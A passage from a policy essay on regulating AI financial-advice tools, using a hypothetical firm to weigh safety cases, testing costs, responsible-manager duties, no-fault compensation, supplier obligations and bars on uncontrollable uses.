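They also envisioned regulators having the power to remove a tool if its provider could not or would not prove what the tool can do. Baker and two other law professors later proposed a licence for tools that use generative AI to match people with financial products (Schwarcz, Baker and Logue, 2025, *Regulating Robo-Advisors in an Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). University of Minnesota Law School's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* quotes Schwarcz as saying that people without expertise can hardly tell whether impressive AI output is any good.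 That is a reason for experts to check a tool before the public uses it.

Proof could come from set tests, an independent audit or a safety case. With set tests, the regulator gives every tool the same invented clients. This is cheap and makes tools easy to compare, but firms will tune their tools to the test unless the regulator keeps the clients secret and replaces them often. An auditor can examine a firm's records and devise new tests. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of ABC's might look like this:

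- **Claim:** The model recommends a portfolio to fewer than 2% of clients who carry card debt and mention it vaguely.
- **Evidence:** It made no such recommendation in 150 test conversations (3/150 is 2%).
- **Assumptions:** The test clients write like real ones, and reviewers notice every failure.
- **Expiry:** The case lapses if the supplier changes the model or ABC edits its instructions.

A model that let 30% of these clients through would fail about 45 of the 150 tests. ABC couldn't launch it, so the $7,500 client would never receive the bad recommendation. But the tests wouldn't account for the client's casual work and lack of savings unless someone had thought to make a claim about emergency money.

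The main weakness of relying on proof is that a firm can test only for dangers it has thought of, and it needs to understand its product and clients to think of them. It would therefore be safer to let proof replace only the duty to know the rules, and to keep the duty to understand the risks.

Testing is also expensive, though firms could share the cost. If 50 small firms used the same tool and split the 15,000 hours of reviews needed for a 0.01% bound, each would pay for 300 hours. The firms would all have to use the same instructions, and the test would need to include clients like theirs.

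Baker and Dellaert worry that oversight could keep new firms out of the market. They also warn that firms may learn what regulators like and build similar models, which could then fail together. In response, they propose that regulators give cash prizes to organisations that devise competitions between robo-advisers. If several competitions measured quality in different ways, firms would have less reason to tune their tools to any one measure. The competitions could reward the best tools, but regulators would still need another way to keep out the worst.

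Regulators would also need staff who can judge the evidence. Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab learn to assess models independently of firms and suppliers, but he doesn't want it to certify them. The FCA is already building its own AI tools, but the examples in National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) are for supervising money laundering controls and wholesale markets, not for testing advice.

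### Expect more of responsible managers

The training standards for human advisers, which at least one of ABC's responsible managers must meet, say little about how to judge an AI system's test results. ASIC could require that knowledge too, either from the same person or from a second manager. It could also define the steps it expects the manager to take, such as:

1. Decide what failure rate will lead the firm to suspend the tool.
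2. Examine the test results for each new model, and the share of planted defects that reviewers catch.
3. Approve or refuse every change to the model or its instructions.
4. Switch the tool off for a planned day each year to test the backup.
5. Record why the remaining risk is acceptable.

If the list included the number of reviews required for a firm of a given size, a manager could check whether 300 clean reviews were enough before approving a model.

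Mills has asked the FCA for this kind of clarity, but firms disagree about how much detail they want. *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail*, a submission from the financial industry body TheCityUK, says some of its members want non-binding examples, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a clearly defined problem. The FCA's October guidance provides some of this clarity. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the regulator will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its models from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them.

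Few people know both financial advice and AI testing, so a manager who does is likely to be expensive. At $250,000 a year, the manager would cost 25 cents per client at a firm with a million clients and $12.50 at a firm with 20,000. Small firms could share a manager, but someone who served ten firms might not know any of their tools well.

A list of steps might encourage managers to treat the steps as a formality. It could also make managers easy to blame for systems they don't control, which is Green's objection to human overseers. Regulators could reduce both risks by treating the list as a minimum and requiring firms to give managers real power to reject or suspend a model. This would not help a manager whose supplier withheld the evidence.

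### Compensate clients regardless of fault

A client who sues ABC today generally has to show a breach of duty, so ABC might reply that it tested the model properly and could not have known about the fault. Under a no-fault rule, that defence would be irrelevant, and the client would only have to show that the advice was defective and cost them money.

Schwarcz and colleagues want stricter duties of care and loyalty for all robo-advisers, in addition to the licence they propose for those that use generative AI. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* describes an argument by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin that AI systems are "risky agents without intentions" and that the law should judge them by objective standards instead of by anyone's state of mind. A no-fault rule would go further by making firms pay for defective advice even if they had met every standard of care.

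Under this rule, the $7,500 client could still receive bad advice, but ABC would have to cover the $420 loss however carefully it had tested the model. The client wouldn't need to find out how the model had interpreted "getting on top of it".

The rule would also protect future clients if enough people were paid to make preventing faults cheaper than compensating for them. Suppose the fault would cost 5,000 clients $420 each, or $2.1 million, and ABC could prevent it by spending $500,000 on better testing. The testing saves ABC money if it has to pay everyone, but not if only one client in ten claims, because ABC then pays just $210,000. Few clients notice small losses, so the rule would have to make firms look for the people they had harmed.

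Good records would make that search easier. Baker and Dellaert suggest a financial version of the "black box" proposed for self-driving cars. It would store the client's data, the product data, the algorithm, the screens the client saw, the market conditions and the outcome. If ABC rented a closed model, it could store almost all of this, but not the algorithm. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) makes auditability and accountability one of its five principles for AI financial planning.

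If 0.5% of clients lost $420 each, compensation would cost an average of $2.10 per client, plus the insurer's expenses and profit. For retirement advice with an average loss of $20,000, compensation would cost $100 per client at the same loss rate. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but a faulty update could affect thousands of clients at every firm that rented the model. Insurers might therefore limit cover or refuse it. The industry could set up a fund to pay for larger losses, but careful firms would subsidise careless ones.

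Firms might also become too cautious. If ABC had to pay whenever a client lost money, it might recommend savings accounts to everyone. The rule could prevent this by covering only advice that no competent adviser would have given on the facts the client disclosed. ABC would then not have to pay just because the market fell. This test is workable for advice about card debt, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a competent adviser would have recommended a particular 40-year retirement plan.

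### Put duties on model suppliers

Legislators could require companies that sell AI models to financial firms to give longer notice of changes, let independent testers examine the models, and report serious faults.

A year's notice would let ABC complete its 15,000 hours of reviews with 10 reviewers instead of the 57 it would need to finish in 60 days. Auditors could examine a model's full written reasoning at the supplier's offices, so the supplier wouldn't have to release text that rivals might use for training. If one licensee found that a model overlooked card debts, the supplier would have to warn the other licensees.

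The idea of a central record of AI incidents predates today's agents. In 2024 Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government build the capacity to investigate such incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The FCA's new reporting expectations cover only the firms it regulates.

Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over critical third parties, which are outside companies that the financial system depends on. The current powers cover only systemic issues. He also wants authorities to agree in advance how they would respond to an AI failure that affected many firms, and to practise that response.

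Suppliers would have to run old models for longer and would probably pass on the cost. They might also stop selling to financial firms in a small market like Australia. They would be less likely to leave if several countries imposed the same duties, so regulators have good reason to coordinate them.

A long notice period can be dangerous when a model has a serious flaw the supplier could fix today. The law could allow urgent repairs as long as the supplier explained them immediately and kept the old version available for comparison. Developers of open-weight models would need different duties because they may not know who uses their models.

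### Bar uses that a firm cannot control

A regulator could also forbid a firm from using an AI system for a task until the firm showed that it could control the system. Before letting its agent pay bills by itself, ABC might have to show that it could hold unusual payments, switch the agent off for a day without missing bills, and identify everyone affected by a fault within a month. Until then, the agent could prepare payments, but a person would have to approve them.

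The UK has parts of such a test. The Paypers reports that in November the FCA said firms should show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create and which controls they need, including in stressful conditions. Mills wants minimum conditions for agents that act for consumers, including a verified link to the customer's identity and a mandate that sets out what the agent may do and how the customer can revoke it. Neither is a ban, though Hong Kong's expectation that a person check a language model's output comes closer to one.

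The SEC's abandoned proposal on conflicts of interest shows how a strict rule can go wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (2025) objects that the proposal would have covered ordinary things like email alerts and call-centre scripts. The article also objects that disclosing conflicts would not have satisfied the rule, although American regulation of advice has long relied on disclosure.

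The objection about breadth is convincing, and a ban should depend on what a system can do with a client's money, regardless of the technology it uses. Disclosure is still a poor alternative to control. It can help a client take account of a known commission, but ABC can't usefully disclose a risk it can't measure.

If ABC refuses people a service, they might get it from an unlicensed agent. Extending regulation to cover such agents could prevent some of this. Until that happens, regulators should probably bar licensed firms only from actions that are hard to reverse and could cost a client a lot. Even a narrow bar would hurt some people, such as those who often miss bills and would benefit from an agent that paid their bills for them.

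### Which changes combine and which conflict

Recommendations are much easier to prove safe when they follow rules. ABC can run all 48 combinations of answers through its rules, so it needs statistical evidence only about how the model fills in the form. But if proof completely replaced the duty to understand, ABC would have less reason to keep its readable rules and might switch to a model that makes every decision, as soon as one passed the tests.

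Requiring firms to prove safety also depends on duties for suppliers, because without enough notice of changes, a firm's evidence may expire before it can collect more. Regulators would need to bar firms that fail to prove safety from giving automated advice to clients, since otherwise those firms could carry on. That bar could conflict with narrow trials, because a firm can't gather evidence about real clients if it isn't allowed to have any. Regulators would therefore need to exempt small, supervised trials.

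No-fault compensation could discourage firms from reporting faults, because each one might mean a large bill. Reports of near misses are easier to protect, since nobody has lost money. For faults that did cause losses, regulators could penalise firms that failed to search for affected clients. They should also ensure that clients are compensated even when the manager followed the list of steps, though that manager might deserve protection from punishment.

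The costs add up, especially for small firms. Suppose a firm with 20,000 clients pays $12.50 per client for a more expert manager and $2.10 per client for compensation. If reviewers cost $100 an hour and 50 firms split the cost of a test, the firm's share adds $1.50 per client, for a total of $16.10. If the firm pays for the whole test, the total is $89.60 per client. For someone investing $7,500, these totals are about 0.2% and 1.2% of their money, while many chatbots are free.
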